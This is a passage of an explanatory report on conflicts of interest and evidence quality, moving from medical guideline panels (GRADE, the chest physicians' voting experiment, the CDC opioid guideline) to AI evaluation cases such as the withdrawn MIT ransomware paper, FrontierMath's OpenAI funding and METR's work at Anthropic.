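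Beaumont also wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", which was too strong even then, because Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that a criminal was using its Claude model to write ransomware for sale. So some attackers did use AI, but the paper gave no usable estimate of how many.

### The withdrawal, and what the title page left out

That autumn MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the authors were working on a new version as fast as they could. TechRadar quotes him as saying that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. These points are much more modest than the claim in the paper's title. The second is also a large concession, because the paper had presented its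 figure as that measurement.

No revised version of the paper seems to have followed. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers October to December, mentions neither the paper nor an update. In May 2026 the business school's article still carried a note that the paper "is being updated".

The school had rewritten that article, now Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, to remove references to the paper. The new version still recommends the paper's three kinds of defence, including using AI to analyse a company's risks. Safe Security sells software that measures and ranks such risks, and the paper had cited the company's own blog to support this advice. The rewrite removed a bad number, but it also removed a useful disclosure, because readers can no longer see that two Safe Security employees helped to write the advice.

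Some ties were missing from the start. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* page lists Siegel as a member, but the paper's title page gives only his MIT positions, and its table of contents has no section on funding or interests. Techzine reports that Safe Security funds the collaboration and that two MIT professors sit on its board, but the company's page lists Siegel and Debayan Gupta, a cryptography professor, as technical advisers, not directors, and doesn't connect Gupta with MIT. The page is undated and doesn't say whether advisers are paid, so it doesn't show what Siegel should have declared in April 2025. But the relationship was not new by then, since Safe Security's *About Us* page dates joint research with MIT to 2018.

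Siegel's advisory seat matters because the MIT authors appeared to be independent of the vendor. A reader who noticed the vendor on the title page could still have assumed that two university researchers had kept its staff from biasing the paper. A full declaration would have weakened that assumption.

An extra line about an advisory board probably wouldn't have stopped the claim, though. The first page already showed the most obvious conflict, that a co-author had co-founded the vendor, and news sites repeated the number anyway. The extra line would have reached even fewer people. The claim was discredited because the paper showed enough of its method for a specialist to see what was wrong. The vendor's involvement may have made critics more suspicious, but Beaumont's objections would have been just as damaging to a paper by four academics with no commercial ties.

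Nobody has shown that Safe Security's commercial interest caused the errors. University researchers also benefit from alarming findings, which attract attention and funding. People with no conflict of interest make mistakes with percentages too.

### Disclosure rules in AI

A working paper on a university centre's website doesn't have to meet any journal's or conference's disclosure rules. AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, whose rules vary.

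NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors of accepted papers to declare their funding and any related financial interests outside the work. Authors put this declaration in the acknowledgements, which they leave out of the version sent to reviewers because it could reveal the authors' identities. The declaration can therefore help readers, but it can't prompt a reviewer to look harder at a test of a product in which an author owns shares. ICML, a conference of similar standing, has asked for less. Under its paper template, a final version should usually thank people who helped, including funding agencies and corporate sponsors.

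The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, has had a stricter rule in recent years. Authors must declare relevant financial and non-financial interests in the final paper, and the call for papers gives a seat on a company's technical advisory board as an example. Siegel would have had to list a current seat at Safe Security under that rule.

Bodies that issue AI guidance tend to ask for less than the conferences, though more people may act on what they publish:

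| Where the work appears | What authors or members must declare | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical journals that use the ICMJE form | Support for the work, and related ties from the past 36 months | Editors and readers |
| NeurIPS | Funding and related financial interests | Readers, but not reviewers |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Funding and other relevant interests, including advisory roles | Readers |
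| OWASP's AI project | No such duty on its governance or sponsorship pages | Not applicable |
| The European AI standards committee | No public declaration of employers or clients | The public sees no list of experts |

Employees of AI developers normally name their employer on their papers, so the largest conflicts in AI research are often the easiest to see. Conflicts are harder to see when academics consult for a developer, hold its shares, or depend on it for free computing power or early access to a model. All the rules in the table rely on these academics to report their own ties. AI has no equivalent of Open Payments that requires companies to report the ties too, so nobody can repeat the dermatology comparison to find out how many AI experts omit ties from their disclosures.

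## Independence rules and the GRADE method in medical guidelines

After panel members declare their conflicts of interest, the panel still has to decide what to do about them. Medical bodies have therefore added rules on who may lead a panel, who may vote and who may fund the work. Many of these bodies also use GRADE, a method for rating evidence. Reformers often promote GRADE and independence rules together, which makes them easy to confuse. However, a panel made up entirely of one company's consultants could follow every step of GRADE, and a panel with no conflicts can still misjudge a badly run trial.

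### Rating the certainty of evidence

A panel begins with a question that names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter, such as deaths or strokes. For each outcome, it then rates how certain it is that the studies show the treatment's real effect. The four levels are high, moderate, low and very low.

Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, explain much of the procedure in a simplified version of the method. Randomised trials start at high. Studies without randomisation start at low, because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that nobody recorded. The panel then looks for reasons to move the rating:

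| Reason | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Patients knew which drug they were taking, and the outcome was how they felt |
| Inconsistency | Down | Two trials find a large benefit and two similar trials find none |
| Indirectness | Down | The trials enrolled adults but the advice is for children |
| Imprecision | Down | The confidence interval runs from a large benefit to a small harm |
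| Publication bias | Down | Trials with disappointing results have probably stayed unpublished |
| Large effect | Up | Babies who slept on their fronts had over four times the odds of sudden infant death |
| Dose-response | Up | Each increase in a radiotherapy dose goes with longer survival without relapse |

The last two reasons apply to studies without randomisation. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating by one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it by two, because hidden differences between groups seldom produce effects that large. The relative risk of 1.26 for guidelines written by authors with company ties is well below 2, and the research behind it was not randomised. This helps explain why the reviewers of that research rated the evidence low or very low.

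A dose-response pattern can mislead. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more often they had pancreatic cancer. This happened because smoking caused the cancer and heavy smokers also drank more coffee.

These rules leave much to the panel's judgement. Review teams have differed on whether one, two or three serious flaws are enough to call a study biased. Guyatt and Wang's group consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable, but they don't expect anyone to establish the right number. They ask teams to state their threshold and explain why they chose it.

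A panel's choice of critical outcomes can also change the overall rating of the evidence, which is normally the lowest rating among those outcomes. Neumann (2014), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, describes a panel that considered whether healthy people should take aspirin to prevent heart disease. The evidence was rated high or moderate for deaths, heart attacks, strokes and bleeding, and low for cancer. The panel called cancer important but not critical, so the overall rating was moderate. If it had called cancer critical, the overall rating would have been low for the same studies.

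### From certainty to strength

A panel judges separately how strongly to recommend a treatment. A strong recommendation means nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment. A weak one, which many panels call conditional, means most would want it but many would not. The panel weighs benefits against harms and burdens, considers what patients value, and may consider cost.

Neumann's example of the blood thinner warfarin shows why the two judgements have to be separate. Some people with an irregular heartbeat, atrial fibrillation, are much more likely than others to have a stroke. Warfarin prevents strokes but causes bleeding, and patients who take it need regular blood tests. The figures are for 1,000 patients treated for a year:

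| Patient's risk of stroke | Compared with | Strokes prevented | Extra bleeds | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Aspirin | 40 | 8 | Strong, for warfarin |
| Moderate | Aspirin | 9 | 8 | Weak, for warfarin |
| Low | No treatment | 5 | 8 | Weak, against warfarin |

The first two rows both have moderate-certainty evidence, but their recommendations differ in strength because the benefit is much larger for high-risk patients.

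In the last row, warfarin causes eight bleeds for every five strokes it prevents. The best available estimate was that patients consider a stroke about three times as bad as a bleed, so the strokes count for 15 against 8 for the bleeds, and warfarin comes out slightly ahead. The panel still advised against it because the gain was small and the blood tests were a nuisance, especially for patients who were mostly young and otherwise healthy. Someone with an interest in selling warfarin could argue that a stroke is ten times as bad as a bleed, which would make the score 50 to 8. GRADE can't prevent this argument, but a panel that follows GRADE has to publish the value it used, so readers can object.

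*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* lists five such exceptions. In all five, a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. One is a treatment that might save the life of someone who is otherwise likely to die. Another is a treatment with a modest benefit that might cause catastrophic harm. For example, testosterone may improve the well-being of men who lack it, but weak evidence suggests that it could help prostate cancer to spread, so a panel could reasonably make a strong recommendation against it for men who have that cancer.

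### How GRADE treats industry-funded studies

Company funding does not by itself lower a study's rating. A large, careful trial paid for by the drug's maker starts with a high rating and can keep it. The funding matters mostly when a panel considers publication bias, because companies have a motive to hold back results that would hurt sales.

Guyatt and Wang's article describes a check of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Journal readers would have seen 48 apparently positive trials and only three others.

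The panel can lower its rating even if it can't name a missing trial. It should consider this when all the available studies are small and companies ran most or all of them. For example, a review of flavonoids, a group of plant compounds, as a treatment for haemorrhoids found large benefits in 11 trials. Industry had sponsored all 11 trials, and the largest had 234 participants.

But this rule might not have stopped the sepsis guideline from recommending Xigris. The recommendation relied on one large trial, not several small ones, and regulators had seen the results. The organisers had stopped the trial early because the drug seemed to be working, but Guyatt and Wang's group list early stopping among the less important signs of bias. A panel using GRADE could therefore still have rated the trial fairly highly, but it could also have lowered the rating, so the choice of panel members would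 have mattered.

### Rules on who may decide

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine published *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*, which became the usual standard in the United States. It advised that panel members should have no conflicts of interest whenever possible. If a panel can't do its work without conflicted members, they should be a minority, and none of them should chair it. Members should sell investments in companies that the guideline could affect, and stop marketing for those companies or sitting on their advisory boards. Funders should have no part in developing the guideline.

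Under the minority rule, panel members with company ties can still have a lot of influence. Suppose seven members of a 15-person panel have such ties, and the panel needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, to recommend anything. The seven can't pass a recommendation alone, but together they can block any they dislike. They may also know the most about the drug, and the other eight may defer to them.

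The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline producers, went further in 2015. Under its principles, nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide whether a recommendation is for or against a treatment or how strong it is. Experts with conflicts can still join discussions where the panel needs their knowledge. If the panel can't avoid having a chair with conflicts, a co-chair without conflicts should lead.

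WHO and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) have their own versions:

| Body | Chair | Conflicted members | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine | No conflicts | A minority at most | No role in development |
| Guidelines International Network | No direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts, or an unconflicted co-chair leads | May advise, but members with direct financial conflicts don't decide | Not covered by its conflict principles |
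| WHO | Should be free of conflicts | Staff can limit a member's part or exclude the member | No company money for guidelines |
| NICE | Stricter limits than for ordinary members | May have to leave for the topics concerned | Mainly public money |

Chairs get stricter rules because they steer the discussion and often help choose the other members. A chair with company ties could pick colleagues who have no ties but already favour the company's drug. The panel would then satisfy a rule that most members have no company ties, but still lean towards the drug.

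### The chest physicians' experiment

The ninth edition of the American College of Chest Physicians' guideline on preventing and treating blood clots, published in 2012, was the fullest test of independence rules together with GRADE. Several large companies sold drugs to prevent or treat clots. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit*, a later critique of such guidelines, reports that the first author of the eighth edition's advice on prevention had declared consulting fees from eight companies, at least six of which made such drugs.

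In 2010, Gordon Guyatt and colleagues on the guideline's executive committee proposed a new arrangement with three parts, summarised in Science Codex's *Conflict of interest in the development of clinical guidelines*. The first gave intellectual conflicts the same weight as financial ones. The second put a methodologist, a specialist in judging research, with no conflicts in charge of each chapter. Nearly all of these methodologists were also doctors. Under the third, people with important conflicts could help prepare and interpret the evidence, but they were supposed to leave before the panel decided what to recommend and how strongly.

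The college rejected 13 of 150 nominees because their financial conflicts were too great. In each of the 14 chapters with recommendations, a leading specialist served as deputy to the methodologist. Seven of the ten deputies had a conflict of interest on at least one recommendation in their own chapter.

Neumann and colleagues later approached 19 methodologists and leading specialists, interviewing 15 and getting comments from the other four. Most of those interviewed said panels had applied the restrictions loosely. "We kept hammering the recommendations more or less until everybody was happy", one methodologist said. Conflicted members kept commenting throughout. The ban on voting had little effect because panels settled most recommendations by agreement.

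At a final conference, the college held anonymous electronic votes on nine disputed questions, out of 628 recommendations. The organisers repeatedly told attendees not to vote where they had a conflict. Neumann and colleagues later asked all 67 attendees how they had behaved and searched their recent publications for ties to the companies concerned. They found that some attendees had conflicts on eight of the nine questions. On seven of those eight, only 5 to 33 percent of them had abstained.

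One vote was on whether orthopaedic patients should get low-molecular-weight heparin (an injected blood thinner) or a compression device with aspirin. The researchers counted 19 attendees with conflicts of interest, one of whom had declared the conflict to the college or in the survey. One of the 19 abstained and the other 18 voted. Heparin won by nine votes.

On the eighth question, which concerned specialised clinics for patients on blood thinners, all 14 attendees counted as conflicted abstained. This result looks better than it was because the search of publications had found no conflicts on that question. The 14 had all declared their own conflicts, and anyone who voted without disclosing one was not counted. They may also have been reminded to abstain when an attendee called out to the speaker during the debate, "You are conflicted".

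The conflicted voters probably did little harm. Even if all of them had sided with the majority, their votes could have decided only two of the eight questions. In the heparin vote, four of the 18 conflicted voters had ties only to aspirin's maker, five only to makers of heparin, and nine to both, so their interests partly cancelled out. In the other vote, on longer-term treatment, the conference preferred warfarin-type drugs to heparin by ten votes. Nine of the 15 conflicted voters had ties only to heparin's makers and one only to warfarin's maker, so most would have favored heparin if money had swayed them.

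Some of the conflicts may have been out of date, and some voters may have misunderstood the policy. Still, the honour system and secret ballot made the rule almost impossible to enforce. Neumann and colleagues suggested software that blocks the votes of people with declared conflicts, but it would have stopped few of these votes, because most of the people who cast them had declared nothing. To stop the others, someone would have had to check the voters' publications before the conference.

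### Half as many strong recommendations

Strong recommendations are for courses of action that suit nearly everyone. They fell from 64 percent of all recommendations in the eighth edition to 33 percent in the ninth.

The new panels also applied GRADE more strictly, and the questions and available studies may also have differed. *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology* (Agoritsas, 2017) says that both the conflict rules and the method strongly affected the strength of recommendations, but comparing two editions can't show how much each contributed. Excluding conflicted experts probably explains little of the drop, since they were seldom excluded. The methodologists' leadership is a more likely explanation. One methodologist thought that the conflict policy had stopped colleagues from making strong recommendations on poor evidence.

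A guideline with fewer strong recommendations isn't necessarily better. If the evidence was good enough for the eighth edition's advice, the ninth made doctors hesitate for no reason. Some specialists worried about how doctors would react when a second panel reviewed much the same studies and reached different conclusions. Nobody has compared patient outcomes under the two editions.

*Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit* argues that the eighth edition went too far in its advice on preventing clots in hospital patients. Most people in hospital qualified for heparin under that advice. Much of the apparent benefit came from preventing clots that doctors found only by scanning patients without symptoms. Most such clots do no harm, while heparin can cause bleeding in anyone who takes it. If that is right, at least some of the ninth edition's caution was an improvement.

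The same critique describes how an excluded expert can still influence doctors outside the guideline. The college restricted the eighth edition author's role in the ninth because of financial and intellectual conflicts. Three months after the ninth edition appeared, the same person was first author of a Canadian guide to preventing clots, partly funded by a grant from Pfizer, which made one of the heparins. That guide used the scanning data again. The author was also the main consultant on clots to the body that accredits Canadian hospitals. An independence rule covers only one document, so the author's influence may have moved to a guide with weaker rules.

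Three of the five members of the interview team, including Neumann and Guyatt, had helped develop GRADE or had a professional stake in it, and they declared this as an intellectual conflict. They report that investigators who had not helped develop the guideline collected and analysed the interviews, but Neumann helped with both tasks. The results are not especially favourable to the policy, which makes them easier to believe.

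The college, now called CHEST, has kept its rules. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023) says that CHEST strives for panels without financial or intellectual conflicts. In an update on treating clots, *Antithrombotic Therapy for VTE Disease* (2021), 13 of the 29 statements (45 percent) were strong. The update covers only part of the ninth edition's subject, so the figure doesn't show that panels have again become more willing to make strong recommendations.

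### How widely panels follow the rules

Few organisations met the Institute of Medicine's standards when it published them. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites an earlier survey by the journal *Nature*, which found that half of more than 200 guidelines gave no information about funding or the authors' financial conflicts. Of 37 organisations that had produced at least five guidelines by late 2010, fewer than half had a conflict-of-interest policy written for guidelines. When researchers checked the 37 against seven of the Institute's standards, no organisation met all seven and nine failed every one.

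Kung, Miller and Mackowiak (2012), in *Failure of Clinical Practice Guidelines to Meet Institute of Medicine Standards*, examined 130 randomly chosen guidelines from the US government's database. The typical guideline met eight of the 18 Institute of Medicine standards they assessed. Among the guidelines that gave information on conflicts of interest, 71 percent of chairs and 90 percent of co-chairs had a conflict. Most of the panels had finished their work before the Institute published its standards, so the figures describe the problem the Institute faced rather than the response to its advice.

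Later surveys show that many organisations now have rules on conflicts of interest, but the rules often say little about how to manage a conflict. *Policies on Conflicts of Interest in Health Care Guideline Development* (Morciano, Basevi and colleagues, 2016) analysed 19 policies from a group of 29 organisations and found that only two mentioned measures such as selling investments. Of the 54 policies that Xun and colleagues reviewed, only 35 addressed what to do about a conflict once it was disclosed, and 29 named specific measures.

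Rules for funders are even less common. Of the 57 manuals that Xun and colleagues reviewed, 28 gave guidance on funding. Five of those 28 recommended limits on the funder's role, and half required authors to state that the funder's interests had not affected the recommendations. Readers have no way to check such a statement, just as they had no way to check Eli Lilly's similar statement about the sepsis guideline.

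A written policy doesn't show what happens in meetings, as the chest physicians' votes made clear. For *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, Graham, Alderson and Stokes (2015) interviewed 14 people who ran or chaired NICE's guideline work. The interviewees generally thought the policy led to independent guidance, but they had to take members' declarations on trust. They also found sending someone out of a meeting disruptive and stressful, though a skilled chair could limit the disruption.

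### Strong advice from weak evidence

Panels also break GRADE's rules on when to make strong recommendations. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates* (Alexander et al., 2014) examined WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 and found that 160 of 289 strong recommendations (55 percent) relied on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of these fitted the accepted exceptions, but a follow-up study found that many did not.

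*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* found a similar pattern in Ireland's national guidelines, where 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64 percent) relied on evidence of low or very low certainty or on no studies at all. The share in individual guidelines ranged from 6 to 100 percent. It reached 100 percent in five guidelines, but three of those dealt with emergencies, where GRADE sometimes allows strong recommendations despite weak evidence.

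Drug company influence is not an obvious explanation here, because WHO doesn't take drug companies' money for guidelines and many of the Irish recommendations concerned matters such as how to spot a patient who is getting worse. Panels have other reasons to sound certain. Some WHO panel members have told researchers they feared that governments would ignore conditional advice. A panel without company ties can therefore still overstate its case, which is a good argument for having a method as well as independence rules.

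How a panel reaches its recommendations also seems to matter. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared recommendations based on expert consensus with those based on a formal review of evidence in American guidelines on heart disease and cancer. Where the evidence was poor, consensus recommendations had about twice the odds of being strong in the heart guidelines and about three times the odds in the cancer guidelines. The panels may have used consensus for different kinds of question, so the approach isn't necessarily the cause.

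Researchers could count these mismatches only because GRADE and similar systems make panels publish both ratings.

### Can panels do without conflicted experts?

According to Healthy Debate (2012), critics of the chest physicians' policy argued that only the leading experts, even if they had conflicts, could understand the finer points of the research and the disease. Rosenbaum makes a similar objection, that strict rules lose the people who know the most.

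The policy was designed to avoid that loss by letting experts advise but not decide, and it partly succeeded. The ten leading specialists were sceptical before the work began, but six of them viewed it more favourably afterwards. All ten valued having a methodologist without conflicts, including those who thought the methodologists had too much power. In 12 of the 14 chapters, the two leaders worked well together.

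It also caused problems. Three methodologists worried that the guideline was less rich because some experts had lost interest or never joined. One specialist said that some colleagues felt too cut off to become fully involved. In the two chapters where the leaders fell out, the specialists thought the methodologists applied GRADE too rigidly, while the methodologists thought the specialists held strong opinions without evidence. The people involved said they wouldn't work on the guideline again.

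The people Graham and colleagues interviewed at NICE also said that conflicts could make it harder to recruit clinical experts. The difficulty must depend on the subject. Thousands of doctors treat diabetes, and government panels on diabetes and cholesterol have mostly found members without company ties. But for a rare disease with only one drug, nearly every doctor who has treated many patients may have worked on the manufacturer's trials. A panel can still take evidence from those doctors and leave the decision to others, but the others must know enough to notice when an adviser is wrong.

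The experiment didn't establish whether expertise improved the recommendations or only made the discussions richer. To find out, researchers would have to compare panels' advice with the results of later trials, which wasn't done here.

### Interests other than money

The chest physicians' rule on intellectual conflicts caused more anger than the rule on money. It covered people whose original studies or research grants bore directly on a recommendation. All the methodologists thought that such work could bias a person's judgement. Only five of the ten leading specialists agreed, and one called the idea "just crap". Another complained that the rule made intellectual contributions seem like a bad thing.

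There is a reasonable case for the rule, since someone who spent ten years on a trial will find it hard to vote that the trial was poor. But the rule can exclude people for doing the relevant research, and its boundaries are hard to draw. Some specialists noticed that it overlooked the methodologists' own commitments to GRADE and to systematic reviews they had written.

How often intellectual conflicts matter depends on how they are defined. Neumann and colleagues searched publications and counted an intellectual conflict only when someone had co-written a trial directly relevant to a vote. They found two across the disputed questions, while a single vote could involve as many as 19 financial conflicts. In *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues examined the same guideline's panellists more broadly and thought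 that intellectual conflicts did make a difference. Brems, Wagner and colleagues (2023) note in *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* that researchers still know comparatively little about these conflicts.

Loyalty to a specialty is harder to separate from money. In 2019 Europe's association of heart surgeons withdrew its support for part of a guideline it had written with the cardiologists' society, after the two disagreed about a trial that compared stents with bypass operations for a narrowed main artery of the heart. Cardiologists insert stents and surgeons perform bypasses, so each group believes in a treatment that it also earns a living from. Disclosing that interest could not remove it, but having both groups on the panel meant that someone had a reason to challenge each side's reading of the trial.

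As Bero and Grundy argued, people can't undo their training, so it is more practical to handle interests like these by including people with a range of views than by excluding those who have such interests.

### The CDC's opioid guideline

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) faced both objections when it wrote its March 2016 guideline on opioids for chronic pain. The agency excluded experts with a financial or promotional relationship with any company whose products the guideline could affect. It also reviewed non-financial interests, such as public statements, and judged that these posed little risk.

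The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for free enterprise, accused the CDC of relying on biased advisers and working in secret. One adviser, the pain specialist Jane Ballantyne, was president of Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, which campaigned for more caution with opioids. She had also been a paid consultant to a law firm that was suing opioid makers. The consulting work was a financial tie, but the CDC's ban covered only ties to companies with products at stake.

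This criticism of the rule was fair. An expert witness against a drug company can lose income if the company's drug turns out to be safer than people thought, just as the company's consultant can if it turns out to be more dangerous. A policy that excludes the consultant but admits the witness looks one-sided, even if consultants have received far more money in total.

The critics had interests as well. A US Senate report in 2018 listed the foundation among groups that had taken money from opioid makers. Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and the ... 2016 Guideline for Prescribing Opioids*, examined comments on the draft from 158 organisations. Those with funding from opioid makers opposed the guideline more often than those without money from the drug and device industries, and none of the comments disclosed the funding. (One of the paper's authors, Andrew Kolodny,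 had co-founded the campaign group that Ballantyne led.)

The CDC responded by opening the draft to public comment for a month and asking a new group of outside advisers to review it. It received more than 4,300 comments and kept the main recommendations.

The more important argument was about the evidence. The CDC used a version of GRADE and rated the evidence for 11 of its 12 recommendations as low or very low. Yet it put 11 of the 12 in its stronger category, for recommendations meant to apply to most patients. One of these was that doctors should avoid raising the daily opioid dose to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine or more, or should carefully justify the decision to do so.

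Defenders could argue that GRADE's exceptions justified strong advice for caution despite weak studies, because nobody had shown that opioids relieve pain over the long term and overdoses were killing thousands of people a year. But patients with chronic pain vary, and some had taken high doses for years without trouble. For those patients, a conditional recommendation would have better reflected what was known.

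Some insurers, states and doctors then treated the 90-milligram figure as a fixed limit and cut patients' doses abruptly. In 2019 the people who wrote the guideline warned that this went beyond their advice and could harm patients. In its 2022 revision, the CDC removed the figure from its 12 recommendations and put five of them in the weaker category.

Barring people with ties to opioid makers had not prevented the mismatch between the strength of the recommendations and the evidence for them. Barring Ballantyne might not have prevented it either, since other advisers and the CDC's own staff also supported the recommendations. The published ratings let anyone, including pain patients with no access to the panel, see the mismatch from the first day, but they didn't stop insurers from using the number and ignoring the rating beside it.

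## Judging AI from evidence the developers control

Even a panel without company ties would have had to set the anaemia target largely from industry-sponsored studies. Panels that judge AI have even less evidence. A drug company must show its trials to a regulator before it can sell a drug, whereas AI developers mostly decide which outsiders see their internal tests and how much the public learns. An independent evaluator can still point out that the evidence doesn't support a developer's claim, but readers can't check that evidence if the developer won't let the evaluator publish it.

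### Trials that manufacturers pay for

The link between authors' company ties and favourable guidelines has a counterpart in the studies that guideline panels read. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, including Lisa Bero, examined it in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). They reviewed 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials by the count in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. These were their estimates for studies that industry sponsored, compared with other studies:

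| Outcome | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Adequate blinding (keeping people unaware of who got which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

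If 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, the first row implies that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh's team rated the quality of the evidence for this as moderate, and the quality of the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low.

The last row is evidence that even a careful panel may miss the bias. Sponsored studies were better blinded than the others, and Lundh and colleagues found no difference in randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes. A panel using the usual checklist would have had no reason to mark the sponsored studies down. The team concluded that the standard checks miss some kind of industry bias.

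Sponsors can hide bias in the research question, as Bero and Grundy pointed out. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for open trial results, lists the framing of questions among the routes to bias that the reviewers described. For instance, a company could test its new drug against too small a dose of the old one. Sponsors' products may also win more often for an innocent reason, because companies pay for large trials of drugs that have already done well in small ones. But that can't easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies.

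### Registering a trial before anyone knows the result

Medicine's main remedy for hidden evidence is to make researchers post a public record of a trial before it starts. The record includes the treatment, the number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the result that will decide whether the treatment worked. Anyone can then see if the trial never appears in a journal, or if researchers who planned to count deaths announce a success on blood pressure instead.

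The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) made clinical trial registration a condition of publication in 2005. A 2007 US law went further, requiring sponsors of many trials to post their results on a government website, usually within a year of the trial's end.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results under the US law. They found in 2020 that 41 percent had reported their results on time and 36 percent hadn't reported them at all. Companies did better than universities. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government hadn't imposed any by then. Registration also works only if somebody compares the registered plan with the published paper. When Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading journals, they found discrepancies in 58 that were serious enough for them to write to the journal.

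The best-known evidence that trial registration had an effect comes from 55 large trials that the US government's heart institute funded. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later. Registration became normal at about that time, but it may not explain the whole drop, since existing treatments had improved and were harder to beat. Because the trials were publicly funded, they also can't show how companies responded.

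Among the most cited trials of recent years, published protocols don't seem to have made much difference to how often the results favoured the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding, of which 364 (89 percent) favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 90 percent where the full protocol was available and 84 percent where it wasn't, a gap that chance could explain. Successful trials attract more citations, so the overall share is probably higher than for trials in general. Only five of the 409 had data that others could freely use.

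Still, a register lets outsiders know what to ask for. Researchers could identify the 22 unpublished antidepressant trials only because the FDA had a record of them. AI safety tests have no comparable public register. A developer could run a test for dangerous capabilities five times and publish the least worrying result, and nobody outside the company would know about the other four.

### FrontierMath

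A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models, so it matters who has seen the answers. Epoch AI, a research group, introduced a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on FrontierMath, and the public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

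Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for this permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement, but even then it didn't mention that OpenAI had the solutions.

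A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that the contracted mathematicians hadn't heard about the funding either, and that most had the impression the questions would stay private. Epoch AI accepted much of this. Its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and it admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

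Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't. But a company can benefit from the answers without training on them. Suppose it has ten versions of a model that are about equally good at mathematics. If it scores all ten on the benchmark and announces the best score, part of that score will come from luck on these particular problems.

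To address this, Epoch AI withheld the solutions to the last 50 problems so that it could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had. If a model did much better on the other 250, that would be reason to suspect a leak. But with only 50 problems, the check could miss a modest advantage from seeing the answers. A model that solves 13 of them scores 26 percent, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16 to 40 percent.

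Independent testing was still useful because it measured the model customers were buying. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and found that it solved about 10 percent of the problems, compared with the roughly 25 percent OpenAI had announced in December. The released model was a different version, and OpenAI had probably given the earlier one more computing power, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating.

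Epoch AI also promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and data access from the outset in future, while accepting a further commission from OpenAI for harder problems. It also lists two grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, $70,000 for improving FrontierMath in March 2025 and $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. This support puts it in a better position to refuse a contract that lets a developer decide when to reveal its own role.

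### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders can often use the models that benchmarks test, but they have a harder time finding out what happens inside a company before a model is released. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it had staff at Anthropic to work out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each model helps build the next, outsiders have less time to check any of them.

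Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held some 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

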